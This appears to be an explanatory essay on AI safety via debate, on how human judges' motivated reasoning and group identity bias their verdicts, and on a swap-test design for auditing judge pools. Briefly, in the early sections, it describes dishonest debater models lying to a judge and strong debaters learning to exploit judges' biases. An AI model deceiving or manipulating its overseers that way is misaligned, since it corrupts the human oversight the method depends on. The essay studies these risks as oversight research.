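# Motivated reasoning and group identity in human judges of moral debates

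## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and why the judge's group identity matters

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the training process rewards it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method to address a limit of ordinary human feedback, in which people rate what a system produces. A rater can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but may miss the one bad step in a proof thousands of pages long. A second AI system, as able as the first, can look for that step and point to it.

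The two systems learn only from the judge's verdict in this training, so it is important to know how people weigh arguments, especially those whose conclusions would put them at odds with their own community. This problem is hardest with moral questions.

### How a debate runs

In a debate about whether it is wrong to eat meat, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, both see the question and state their answers. Alice says that eating meat is wrong, and Bob says that it is not. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. Alice might begin with the suffering of pigs in industrial sheds. Bob might reply that this is an objection to industrial farming but not to eating beef from open pasture, and Alice might answer that a steer raised on pasture still loses most of its life. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is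 the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge with a sentence such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A learning algorithm then uses the verdict as a reward, so the debaters become more likely to make the kind of statement that won. Both debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, as in the programs that mastered Go. To save human time, the 2018 proposal also trains another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with, which still reflects the judges' standards.

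In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. The hope is that both will find that honesty is the best way to win.

### What the judge has to be able to do

That hope depends on one claim from the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

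Their example of counting prime numbers shows why one might believe it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge cannot count that far. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points it out. She then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a false one. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can expose Alice's false claim by checking whether that number is prime.

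Irving and colleagues generalise the point with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be the judge, a procedure that reads a question *q* and a series of statements and returns yes or no in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins if

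∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … *H*(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

or in words, if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until *H* says yes. A judge who only checks a single proof from a single adviser can settle the problems in the class NP. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play on both sides, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe to be far larger.

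This is an impressive result, but it assumes that *H* makes no mistakes, an assumption that Irving and colleagues acknowledge a better theory would have to relax. The debate about meat will probably end in a statement such as "an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person", not in a number that somebody can test, and *H* is a human being with a view on that statement. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists "good human input" as a key assumption in its sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. This means that human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant questions.

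In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues describe one way a judge's existing beliefs could distort a debate. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They connect this with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits what one already believes instead of by whether it is valid. They offer five possible remedies, which are to take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, give more weight to people who judge well, change the setting or the instructions, find out which questions people cannot judge with confidence, and teach people to judge better. They add that strong debaters would learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

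They were less confident about moral questions. They wrote that one can believe debate works for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They asked for experiments on moral questions with biased judges. Their first remedy, a vote, also requires that errors differ at random from one judge to the next, a condition they did not spell out. If most of the judges share an error, the vote will not cancel it, and people in the same group are likely to share some errors.

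### Wanting a conclusion

While belief bias concerns what a judge already thinks, a second line of research concerns what a judge wants. Most later work starts from Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes two kinds of goal people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. Both goals affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use those they consider most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

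The debate about meat might have two judges, a cattle rancher whose family and neighbours all raise beef and a vegan who lives in a housing co-operative with other vegans. When Alice describes the industrial shed, the rancher may recall the care he takes over his own animals, and the vegan may recall an undercover film. Both are being honest, but they may not notice that they searched their memories selectively. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity": people do not realise that with a different goal they would have recalled different things and might have justified the opposite conclusion.

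According to the same account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Kunda notes that they often give way when they meet strong opposing arguments. Debate can make it harder for the rancher to keep the conclusion he wants, because Alice confronts him with strong arguments he would not have looked for. It can also make it easier, because Bob gives him a well-made justification he might never have built himself. The theory does not predict which effect is larger.

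Telling judges to be accurate is not enough either. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who were warned that they would have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In two of the studies the warning helped only if it came before the evidence, and in another it made people's predictions worse because they thought harder about irrelevant details. More importantly, the participants in these experiments, unlike the rancher, had no reason to prefer one conclusion to another. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the desire to be accurate and the desire to reach a particular conclusion as separate quantities, so a judge may strongly want to be right and also strongly want Bob to be right.

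### When the wish comes from a group

People can want a conclusion to be true for many reasons, including money or an easy life. A review by Hutmacher and colleagues lists veganism among the topics on which researchers have found motivated reasoning. They think the most promising predictor of its strength is how central the topic is to a person's sense of who they are, but they call for more research on whether that covers every case. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that aims to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a group one belongs to. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, describes the goal in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) as forming beliefs that maintain a person's status in a group with shared values. In the interview *Identity* (2017), he uses "group" broadly to mean any set of people connected by a distinctive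 set of values, whether or not they are aware of the connection.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, argues that reasoning this way often serves a person's interests. One person's mistaken belief about climate change has no effect on the climate, but holding a belief that their peers reject can make them seem stupid or untrustworthy. The rancher is in much the same position. If he decides that eating beef is wrong, the number of cattle that go to slaughter will hardly change, and he will still have to face his neighbours at the next auction. Kahan describes the motive as an unconscious habit of mind formed by group life, so it may still influence a debate judge whose verdict is secret and has no social consequences for him.

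Cultural cognition is the name of Kahan's research programme on this subject. Its thesis, in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2018), a glossary of the programme's terms, is that cultural commitments shape what people believe the facts to be, as well as what they want done about them. To test it the researchers need a measure of group membership, and they use values instead of party labels. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, explains the two scales, which he and his collaborators adapted from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky:

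- Hierarchy against egalitarianism: whether goods, offices and duties should follow rank and social role. Survey items ask, for example, whether the push for equal rights has gone too far and whether wealth should be more equal.
- Individualism against communitarianism: whether people should fend for themselves or society should look after its members. Items ask whether government interferes too much in daily life and whether society must meet everyone's basic needs.

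Respondents mark how far they agree with each item, and their two scores place them on a map with four corners. The rancher fits the hierarchical individualist corner, which Kahan illustrates with the cowboy from cigarette advertisements. This cowboy resents outside interference, runs his ranch by strict roles, and is likely to dismiss the warming effect of his cows' methane. The vegan might well belong in the opposite corner, but the scales do not ask about diet, and a group that forms around food could include people from different corners. Kahan's team developed the items on Americans, and he suspects that they would work poorly if simply translated. A developer who recruits judges in several countries could not use them unchanged.

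A more serious gap between this programme and moral debates is that Kahan's theory is about disputed facts. Because evidence can settle whether humans are warming the planet but not whether progressive taxation is just, he finds it puzzling that Americans fight harder over the first. His theory applies directly to the many factual claims in a debate about meat, such as how much methane cattle emit or whether people stay healthy without meat. Applying it to the moral premises as well extends the theory, and that extension needs its own evidence.

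### Other reasons for the same verdict

Suppose the rancher votes for Bob. The rancher may be protecting their group identity, but that is one of several possible explanations. A developer needs to know which is true before deciding whether to correct the verdict.

The judge may simply have already believed that eating meat is permissible and discounted Alice's argument because it disagreed. This is confirmation bias, in which the prior belief causes the biased judgement. Kahan argues that researchers often confuse it with identity protection, because a judge who protects an identity will usually also hold the matching prior belief. On his account, the group commitment causes both the belief and the lenient reading of Bob, so the belief does not cause the leniency. The two accounts predict different results when people have no prior belief. In experiments on nanotechnology, an unfamiliar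 subject, participants divided along cultural lines once they had read about it, which confirmation bias does not predict. The predictions also differ in a swap test, where an experimenter changes only what a conclusion means for the judge's group. Without such designs, the two biases are hard to separate. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that what people believe and what they would like to believe mostly coincide, and that both probably contribute to biased judgement.

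Or he may not know much about the subject. The Project's glossary calls this explanation "knowledge deficit". If it is correct, the dispute should fade as people get more information. Kahan rejects it as an account of polarised issues. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* he writes that "motivated cognition can make us stupid, but it is not a consequence of stupidity". If he is right, longer and more informative debates would not be enough. But he also warns those who favour motivated reasoning as an explanation that it is circular if the only evidence that a belief serves a purpose is that the person holds it.

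Finally, the rancher may have thought about the moral status of animals for years and concluded that it is lower than Alice's argument requires. He follows her reasoning and accepts her facts but rejects her premise, and he would still reject it if all his neighbours became vegan. This is moral disagreement and needs no correction, but his vote looks the same as in the other cases.

### The missing answer key

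With factual questions, a developer can get around this problem. The only experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in full used handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, the right answer won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The experiment also showed that successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and that a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues traced this to a probable cause, a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater therefore could not point to the blank paper where an 8 would have had a stroke.

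They could do all this because every image came with a label. The labels were an independent record of the right answers, so they showed how often the judge erred and in which direction. The factual parts of the meat debate can be checked in a similar way. If ranchers consistently vote for a low figure for methane from cattle, somebody can compare that figure with measurements.

No such record exists for whether eating meat is wrong. When the rancher votes for Bob and the vegan votes for Alice, the split does not show which of them, if either, has misjudged the arguments. Agreement would not show that the judges were right, since two ranchers might agree for the same bad reason. The 2018 paper proposes checking its verdict-predicting model by showing the same debate to the model and to a human, but this measures how closely the model copies the human, bias included. UK AISI avoids the problem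 by restricting its sketch to research questions that involve no value judgements, and on which it expects people to have less systematic bias. A developer who wants to train on moral questions has to choose a judge pool, the people from whom judges come. A pool of mostly ranchers would reward different answers from a pool of mostly vegans, and the developer would have no correct label to check either set against.

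## How group identity changes the weight a judge gives an argument

Nobody can mark the rancher's vote right or wrong. It is still possible to ask how far Alice's argument moved him, and whether it would have moved him further if he had no neighbours to face. Kahan frames this question with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

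posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the judge thought the conclusion was before the debate, and the posterior odds how likely he thinks it is afterwards. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is the evidential weight of what he has heard:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | conclusion true) ÷ P(evidence | conclusion false)

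A ratio of 4 means the judge would be four times as likely to meet this evidence if the conclusion were true as if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the conclusion, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Using the rule for a moral conclusion assumes that a person can be more or less confident that eating meat is wrong, much as they can about a date in history.

A judge's verdict alone cannot show whether he is biased. Suppose that Alice's argument about the steer raised on pasture deserves a weight of 4. Judge A doubts her conclusion and starts at odds of 1:4. He gives the argument its full weight, as a fair judge should, and ends at 1:1. Judge B starts undecided, at 1:1, but his family raises cattle and the conclusion is unwelcome. He ignores the argument, giving it a weight of 1, and stays at 1:1 when he should have moved to 4:1, or 80%. Both judges now think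 it as likely as not that eating meat is wrong, and either could vote either way.

A developer who asked judges for their odds before and after the debate would see that Judge B did not move, but he might have a good reason. Kahan imagines six people who read a study on whether humans are warming the climate. All six think the study deserves a weight of 3. Two of the three Republicans, Ron and Rose, had already read it, so they correctly give it a weight of 1 the second time to avoid counting it twice. The third, Rita, triples her odds from 0.01:1 to 0.03:1 and still thinks the claim is almost certainly false. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 0.5:1 to 1.5:1 and now thinks it is probably true. Before reading, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans thought humans were probably responsible. Afterwards, all three Democrats did, but still only one Republican. The gap between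 the parties doubled although nobody was biased. Like Ron, Judge B may have already taken the argument into account, having heard the one about the steer years ago.

### How the bias enters

Bayes' theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, which measures the weight of a piece of evidence, but not how to estimate it. A judge who wants the truth estimates it using criteria that are independent of his existing beliefs and wishes. On Kahan's account, a judge who is protecting his group identity unknowingly bases the estimate on how accepting the argument would affect his standing in the group.

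Kahan illustrates this with an experiment he ran with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman in 2011. They showed members of the public the profiles of scientists with excellent credentials, such as a professor of meteorology at MIT who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. People tended to call him an expert when he held the usual position in their own cultural group. Denying that a scientist is an expert is a way to give his opinion no weight as evidence.

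The damage depends on how large the bias is and how many arguments the judge hears. Suppose Alice makes three independent arguments that each deserve a weight of 4, and the judge starts at odds of 1:4 that she is right. A fair judge multiplies his odds by 64 and ends at 16:1. A judge who halves the weight of every unwelcome argument multiplies them by 8 and ends at 2:1, so he reaches the same conclusion with less confidence. A judge who gives each argument a weight of 1 stays at 1:4 however many he hears.

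If Bob then answers with three equally strong opposing arguments, the fair judge returns to 1:4. The judge who halves the weight of Alice's arguments but accepts Bob's in full ends at 1:32, or about 3%. A balanced debate has made him much surer of what his group believes.

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of studies on whether it deters crime, keeping the methods the same while changing the results. People rated the studies as stronger when the results agreed with their own views, and both sides said afterwards that they had become more confident. Kahan thinks the experiment comes close to proving the point, but he repeats two objections to it. The only evidence that people's views had moved further apart was their own report. They had also stated their position just before reading, so they may have felt obliged to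 deny that the other side's evidence had affected them. Later experimenters avoided the second problem by showing each person only one version of the evidence and comparing groups.

### One video, two protests

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit, a position much like that of a debate judge (*They Saw a Protest*, 2012). Protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building, and the protesters said they had only argued with passion. Both sides agreed that a video was the key evidence.

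All the jurors watched the same scenes, but half believed that the protesters were opposing abortion outside an abortion clinic, while the rest believed that they were outside a military recruitment centre on a college campus, opposing the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which kept openly gay and lesbian people out of the armed forces. The Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* explains that the footage came from a 2009 protest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where members of the Westboro Church, known for preaching against gay people, drew a large crowd of counter-demonstrators. The project's team selected scenes from 90 minutes of film and checked with a group of judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either description.

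The jurors were about 200 American adults, whom the researchers sorted into groups using the two scales of cultural cognition. These are the shares of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Cultural group | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% | +35 points |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% | −31 points |
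| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% | +21 points |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% | −21 points |

Most hierarchical communitarians saw no blocking when they thought the protesters opposed abortion, but about three quarters saw it when they thought the protesters supported gay soldiers. Egalitarian individualists showed the opposite pattern. Jurors split in a similar way on whether the protesters had screamed in people's faces. They also decided whether the protesters had broken a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening people entering or leaving. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, those decisions also depended largely on what the jurors thought of abortion and military recruiting.

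The experiment is small. If the four groups were of similar size, each percentage in the table comes from about 25 people and could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. The reversal in the first two rows is too large to be sampling error, but the exact figures are unreliable, and the evidence for the other two groups is weaker.

It is also unclear whether people saw different things or only described them differently. "Blocked" is partly a word of blame. A juror who saw a woman walk around a line of protesters might say they had blocked her if he disliked their cause and that she had walked around them if he liked it, even though he pictured the same events either way. This distinction hardly matters for a court or a debate, because the verdict changes in both cases. It matters more when choosing a remedy, since showing the video again would not help a juror whose picture of events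 was already accurate.

### How large the effect is on average

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Peter Ditto and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 51 experiments, which had more than 18,000 participants in total. Each compared how people evaluated otherwise identical information when it supported their politics and when it challenged them. The average correlation between how well the information suited a person's politics and how favourably they evaluated it was *r* = 0.245.

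That correlation is equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation between two conditions of equal size. Its square is 0.06, so political fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's evaluations. In the protest experiment, the 21-point changes in the two less extreme groups correspond to correlations of 0.2 to 0.25, which are close to the average, and the 31-point and 35-point changes are above it. A developer can therefore expect a moderate bias in a typical judge, not a complete reversal, though a moderate bias can still decide many close debates.

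Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255, too close to tell apart. This finding drew the most attention. Many psychologists had expected a larger effect among conservatives, because earlier research had linked conservatism to a stronger need for certainty and order.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost (2019) rejected this conclusion in *False Equivalence*. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, and in ways that made a difference between left and right unlikely to appear. They also denied that the experiments measured bias at all, because a person who doubts a surprising result may be reasoning well, and researchers need some standard of accuracy before they can call the doubt a bias. Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered the central issues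 in American politics and gave both sides similar reasons and opportunities to be biased. They also said they had selected the designs in which rational updating was least plausible as an explanation.

The averages support rough symmetry between American liberals and conservatives across the topics tested. They do not establish it for any single topic, and they are even weaker evidence about other groups, such as ranchers and vegans. Baron and Jost's second complaint matters more for debate because it applies to almost every experiment in the collection.

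### Motive or prior belief

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that an experimenter who changes whether a conclusion is welcome to a group usually also changes whether the group's members already believed it. If they then rate the evidence differently, either change could be the cause.

Prior belief can produce the effect without any motive. In the meat debate, Alice quotes a vet who says that cattle raised on pasture suffer badly during transport. Beforehand, the vegan judge thought this was 80% likely, and the rancher thought it was 20% likely. Both assume there is an even chance that the vet is reliable, meaning that she is always right. Otherwise, they assume she is guessing and will be right half the time. After hearing the quote, how likely should each judge think it is that the vet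 is reliable?

Vegan: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

Rancher: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

The vegan now considers the vet fairly trustworthy and the rancher does not, although both have followed Bayes' theorem exactly and neither wants anything to be true. Kahan found the same pattern with the scientific experts. But the two judges have given the vet's testimony the same weight, which is awkward for his interpretation. The chance that she makes the claim is 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3 for both judges. The vegan's odds go from 4:1 to 12:1 and the rancher's from 1:4 to 3:4. People can disagree sharply about how good a source is and still update their odds by the same factor, so a low rating for an expert does not prove that a person gave the expert's opinion too little weight.

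In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on Kahan's experiment with numerical skill, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) find the objection compelling. They also suggest that people who cannot interpret a table of scientific results may fall back on what they already firmly believed, which would produce the same result. Debate judges will often be in that position because they know less than the systems they supervise. A rancher who cannot follow an argument about animal cognition may vote for Bob because of his prior beliefs, without thinking of his neighbours.

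One of several replies is that the prior belief may itself come from a motive. If the rancher believes that pasture cattle are content because everyone around him has always needed to believe it, adjusting statistically for his prior belief would hide part of the effect the researcher is looking for. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept this possibility but note that the prior could equally well be rational and that the experiments cannot distinguish the two. Ditto and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, also acknowledged the problem, calling it "an empirical catch-22".

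Kahan replies by changing the motive and leaving the prior belief alone. In a climate change experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2015, some participants first read about geoengineering, or large technical projects to cool the planet. People with strong pro-market values tend to doubt that humans are warming the climate, and geoengineering offers them a solution that does not restrict business. After reading about it, they judged the evidence for warming to be much stronger. People with anti-market values found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter limits on emissions. The reading contained nothing about whether the climate was warming, so it should have made no difference if people were judging the evidence by their prior beliefs.

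This is good evidence for a motive, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. A free-market enthusiast may suspect that climate scientists exaggerate because they want more regulation. If he learns that some of them are working on a solution without regulation, he has a reason to trust them more, based on what he believes about scientists rather than what he wishes were true. The nanotechnology experiments, in which people divided along cultural lines over a subject they knew nothing about, have a similar weakness, because those people could still have firm opinions about whether industry tells the truth about new products.

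In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler got around the problem of prior beliefs by designing a message that people should find equally credible in either direction, whatever they already believed.

Participants in the experiment answer a factual question about a quantity, on a politically sensitive subject such as crime or immigration. They give a median guess, a number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then see a message that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message comes at random from one of two sources, one that always tells the truth and one that always says the opposite. Participants estimate the probability that it came from the truthful source.

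By the participant's own account, there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher than the guess. The truthful source would therefore say "higher" with probability 0.5, and so would the false one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change the participant's estimate of whether the source is truthful. The same applies to "lower". Because each message is relative to the participant's own guess, a conservative and a liberal with completely different guesses should each trust the two messages equally. If they trust one direction more than the other, their prior beliefs about the answer cannot explain it.

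Thaler's participants were readier to believe a message that moved the answer towards the position their party favoured, on subjects that included climate change, gun laws, racial discrimination, income mobility, crime and immigration. Inferring motivated reasoning from this requires that people report their real medians, because someone who privately believes a more extreme number than they admit would have an honest reason to favour one message. With that reservation, the experiment is the most convincing evidence available that some of the effect comes from what people want to be true. It does not show how much of the average correlation of 0.245 comes from motive rather than prior belief, and it does not distinguish wishes that come from the group from others that party members might share.

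A developer could repeat the experiment with ranchers and vegans on the factual parts of the meat debate. Each judge would guess the share of greenhouse gases that comes from cattle, then be told that the figure is higher or lower than their guess. The experiment would not work for the moral part, because "Eating meat is wrong" has no median and no true value that a source could report or misreport.

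### Why a debate designer should care which it is

In Judge B's case, the two explanations lead to different decisions. Suppose two ranchers hear one of Alice's arguments, which deserves a weight of 4, and both end at odds of 1:4 and vote for Bob. The first began at 1:16 and gave the argument its full weight. A second argument of the same strength would take him to 1:1 and a third to 4:1, so a longer debate would give him the information he needs. The second rancher began at 1:4 and gave the argument a weight of 1 because he found its conclusion unwelcome. A longer debate will leave him at 1:4. Kahan expects groups who reason this way to never converge, however much valid evidence they receive, unless somebody changes what the belief means for their identity.

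If a developer mistakes the first rancher for the second and discounts his votes as biased, she loses a judge who was weighing arguments properly but started far from Alice's conclusion. If she mistakes the second for the first, she will run extra rounds of debate that have no effect, or that make him more confident if he accepts Bob's replies in full.

Information corrects a prior belief only when the judge weighs new arguments independently of that belief. A third rancher might have no concern for his group but show confirmation bias, dismissing Alice's sources because they contradict him. Kahan points out that confirmation bias also prevents people from correcting a mistake when they receive valid evidence. A longer debate would not help this judge any more than it would help the one with a motive. Making the conclusion less threatening to ranchers would not help him either, because he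 never felt threatened.

Kahan's theory explains identity protection partly by how little an ordinary person loses from a false belief about the climate, which suggests that a developer might counter it by paying judges for careful work. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a difficult case for the idea that identity protection serves people's interests. In some conservative American groups, scepticism about Covid vaccines became a sign of membership, and many people kept to it when it could have killed them. Some of them may simply have believed that the vaccines were dangerous, so the case does not prove that identity outweighed survival, but it does suggest that a modest bonus might not be enough to make judges careful.

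### Auditing a judge pool with a swap test

The protest experiment was a swap test, and a developer can use the same design to check judges without an answer key, because the test doesn't require knowing whether the protesters blocked the door. If the cause of the protest is irrelevant to that question, judges should give the same answers for both descriptions. If the answers differ, something other than the video affected them.

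To run one, a developer needs a debate transcript that makes sense in two versions. Suppose Alice and Bob argue over whether the police were wrong to clear a group of protesters from the steps of a county office. In version X the protesters are ranchers who oppose new limits on grazing. In version Y they are vegans who oppose a new slaughterhouse. Every other word is identical. The developer assigns each judge at random to one version, so that nobody can see the comparison and adjust their answer to look consistent. She then records the share *p* of each group who vote for Alice, who says that the police were wrong. With *r* for rancher judges and *v* for vegan judges, the measure is a difference in differences:

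D = [*p*(r, X) − *p*(r, Y)] − [*p*(v, X) − *p*(v, Y)]

Suppose 200 ranchers and 200 vegans take part, with 100 from each group reading each version, and the results are these:

| Judges | X: ranchers protest | Y: vegans protest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranchers | 70% | 45% | +25 points |
| Vegans | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

D is 25 − (−10), or 35 percentage points. The first subtraction, within each group, removes anything that makes its members favour Alice in both versions, such as a general distrust of the police. The second removes anything that makes one version more persuasive to everybody. If a protest about grazing sounded less threatening to all readers, for example, both differences would rise by the same amount and D would not change. If group identity had no effect, D would be close to zero.

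The same calculation for *They Saw a Protest* gives 35 − (−31) = 66 points for hierarchical communitarians compared with egalitarian individualists, and 21 − (−21) = 42 points for the other two groups.

An audit needs many judges. With 100 per cell, the margin of error on D is about ±19 points, so an estimate of 35 could reflect a true value anywhere from 16 to 54. Reducing the margin to ±10 points would take about 365 judges per cell, or nearly 1,500 in total. Misclassifying judges also weakens the test. Kahan treats party, religion, region and cultural values as imperfect proxies for an underlying disposition that nobody observes directly, and he recommends using whichever predicts best. If a developer put 20% of each group in the wrong category, a true effect of 35 points would appear as 21.

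She should also test the people who will judge. Kahan warns against relying on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in this kind of research. Its workers lean left and have taken part in 300 studies on average, and the conservatives among them may differ from conservatives elsewhere. That is a flaw for a researcher studying the American public, but a developer who recruits judges from such a marketplace needs to know how those workers behave, and national survey results could mislead her.

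A large D shows that the verdicts depend on which group a conclusion suits, but it does not show which group is responsible. In the example it is tempting to say that ranchers are more biased than vegans, because they changed by 25 points and the vegans by only 10. Let *t* be the effect that version X has on everybody, and let *b*ᵣ and *b*ᵥ be the biases of the two groups. The data give two equations:

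*t* + *b*ᵣ = 25

*t* − *b*ᵥ = −10

Subtracting one from the other gives the sum of the two biases, 35, but not each group's share of it. If *t* is zero, the ranchers' bias is 25 and the vegans' is 10. If *t* is 7.5, both are 17.5. If *t* is 15, the ranchers' is 10 and the vegans' is 25. The dispute between Ditto's team and its critics over bias on the left and right has a similar difficulty, since comparing the two sides is fair only if the materials are equally favourable to both.

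Prior belief also remains a possible explanation. Ranchers might honestly think, from what they have seen, that animal-rights protesters are more disruptive than other ranchers, and imagine the scene on the steps accordingly. The developer can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by having both debaters agree on a detailed account of what the protesters did, which leaves judges less to imagine.

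Moral debates have no rule that makes a protest's cause irrelevant. The protest experiment did, because the American Constitution lets a court punish people for obstruction but not for their opinions. In a moral debate, a vegan might hold, after careful thought, that blocking a doorway is justified to save animals' lives but not to save grazing rights. Her vote would change between the versions and raise D, just as identity protection does. The developer can ask judges in advance whether the cause ought to matter. If most of them say no and their verdicts still depend on it, they are inconsistent by their own standards. If most say yes, the developer has found a moral disagreement, which the test gives her no grounds to correct.

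Because each judge reads only one version, the audit also cannot identify a biased individual, only measure bias across a group. A D near zero might mean that the judges were fair, or that they skimmed the description and did not notice who was protesting. The audit also measures behaviour only on questions that have a convincing second version. Nobody can write a version of "eating meat is wrong" that ranchers would welcome and that is identical in every morally relevant way, so a developer has to infer how judges will treat that debate from how they treated the one about the police.

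The test also requires two groups that want different things. If all the judges were ranchers, there would be nothing to subtract in the second step, and a bias they all shared would look exactly like a difference in how persuasive the two versions are.

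## How people judge arguments about moral questions

Most experiments on group identity asked people about facts, such as whether protesters blocked a door. A judge in the meat debate also has to assess arguments that something is wrong or ought to stop. People judge moral arguments more harshly when they dislike the conclusion, and some of this harshness may be reasonable. Researchers have some idea of how it happens, but they know less about how much of it comes from group loyalty.

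### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome conclusions

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) asked 54 students at the University of Michigan to rate short arguments, each with one premise and one conclusion. The arguments covered seven disputed issues, including the death penalty, hitting children and adoption by gay couples. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and its counterpart for keeping it was that an executed person never commits another crime. The students had given their own opinions on the issues four to six weeks earlier. They were told to rate only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

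The reminder did not prevent the bias. On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated arguments against their own position about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading them. When they later listed their thoughts about a conclusion, they generally wrote more if they opposed it, and most of what they wrote was refutation. The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. The students said they knew less about these issues and mostly had weaker feelings about them.

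Edwards and Smith explain this as a difference in effort. Any argument brings some of the reader's own beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader searches memory for evidence against it. If it agrees with them, the reader mostly takes it at face value. The reader's final rating therefore reflects counter-evidence against only one side. In the meat debate, the rancher would test Alice's claims about pigs against what he knows and accept Bob's claims about pasture with little scrutiny.

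In a second experiment, 85 students at Brown University, all with similar knowledge of the death penalty, read the argument for abolishing it. Those who disagreed wrote 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 among those who agreed. Strong feelings increased the bias. Among students who opposed abolition equally firmly, the more emotional ones rated the argument lower and wrote more objections, but many of these were the same objection in different words.

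None of this shows that the students were protecting a group identity, and Edwards and Smith leave open why people defend their beliefs. Cohen et al., in *When Beliefs Yield*, suggest that supporters of the death penalty may cling to the belief that it deters murder because the belief reinforces their identity as conservatives. But a student might also feel strongly about hitting children because of her own childhood.

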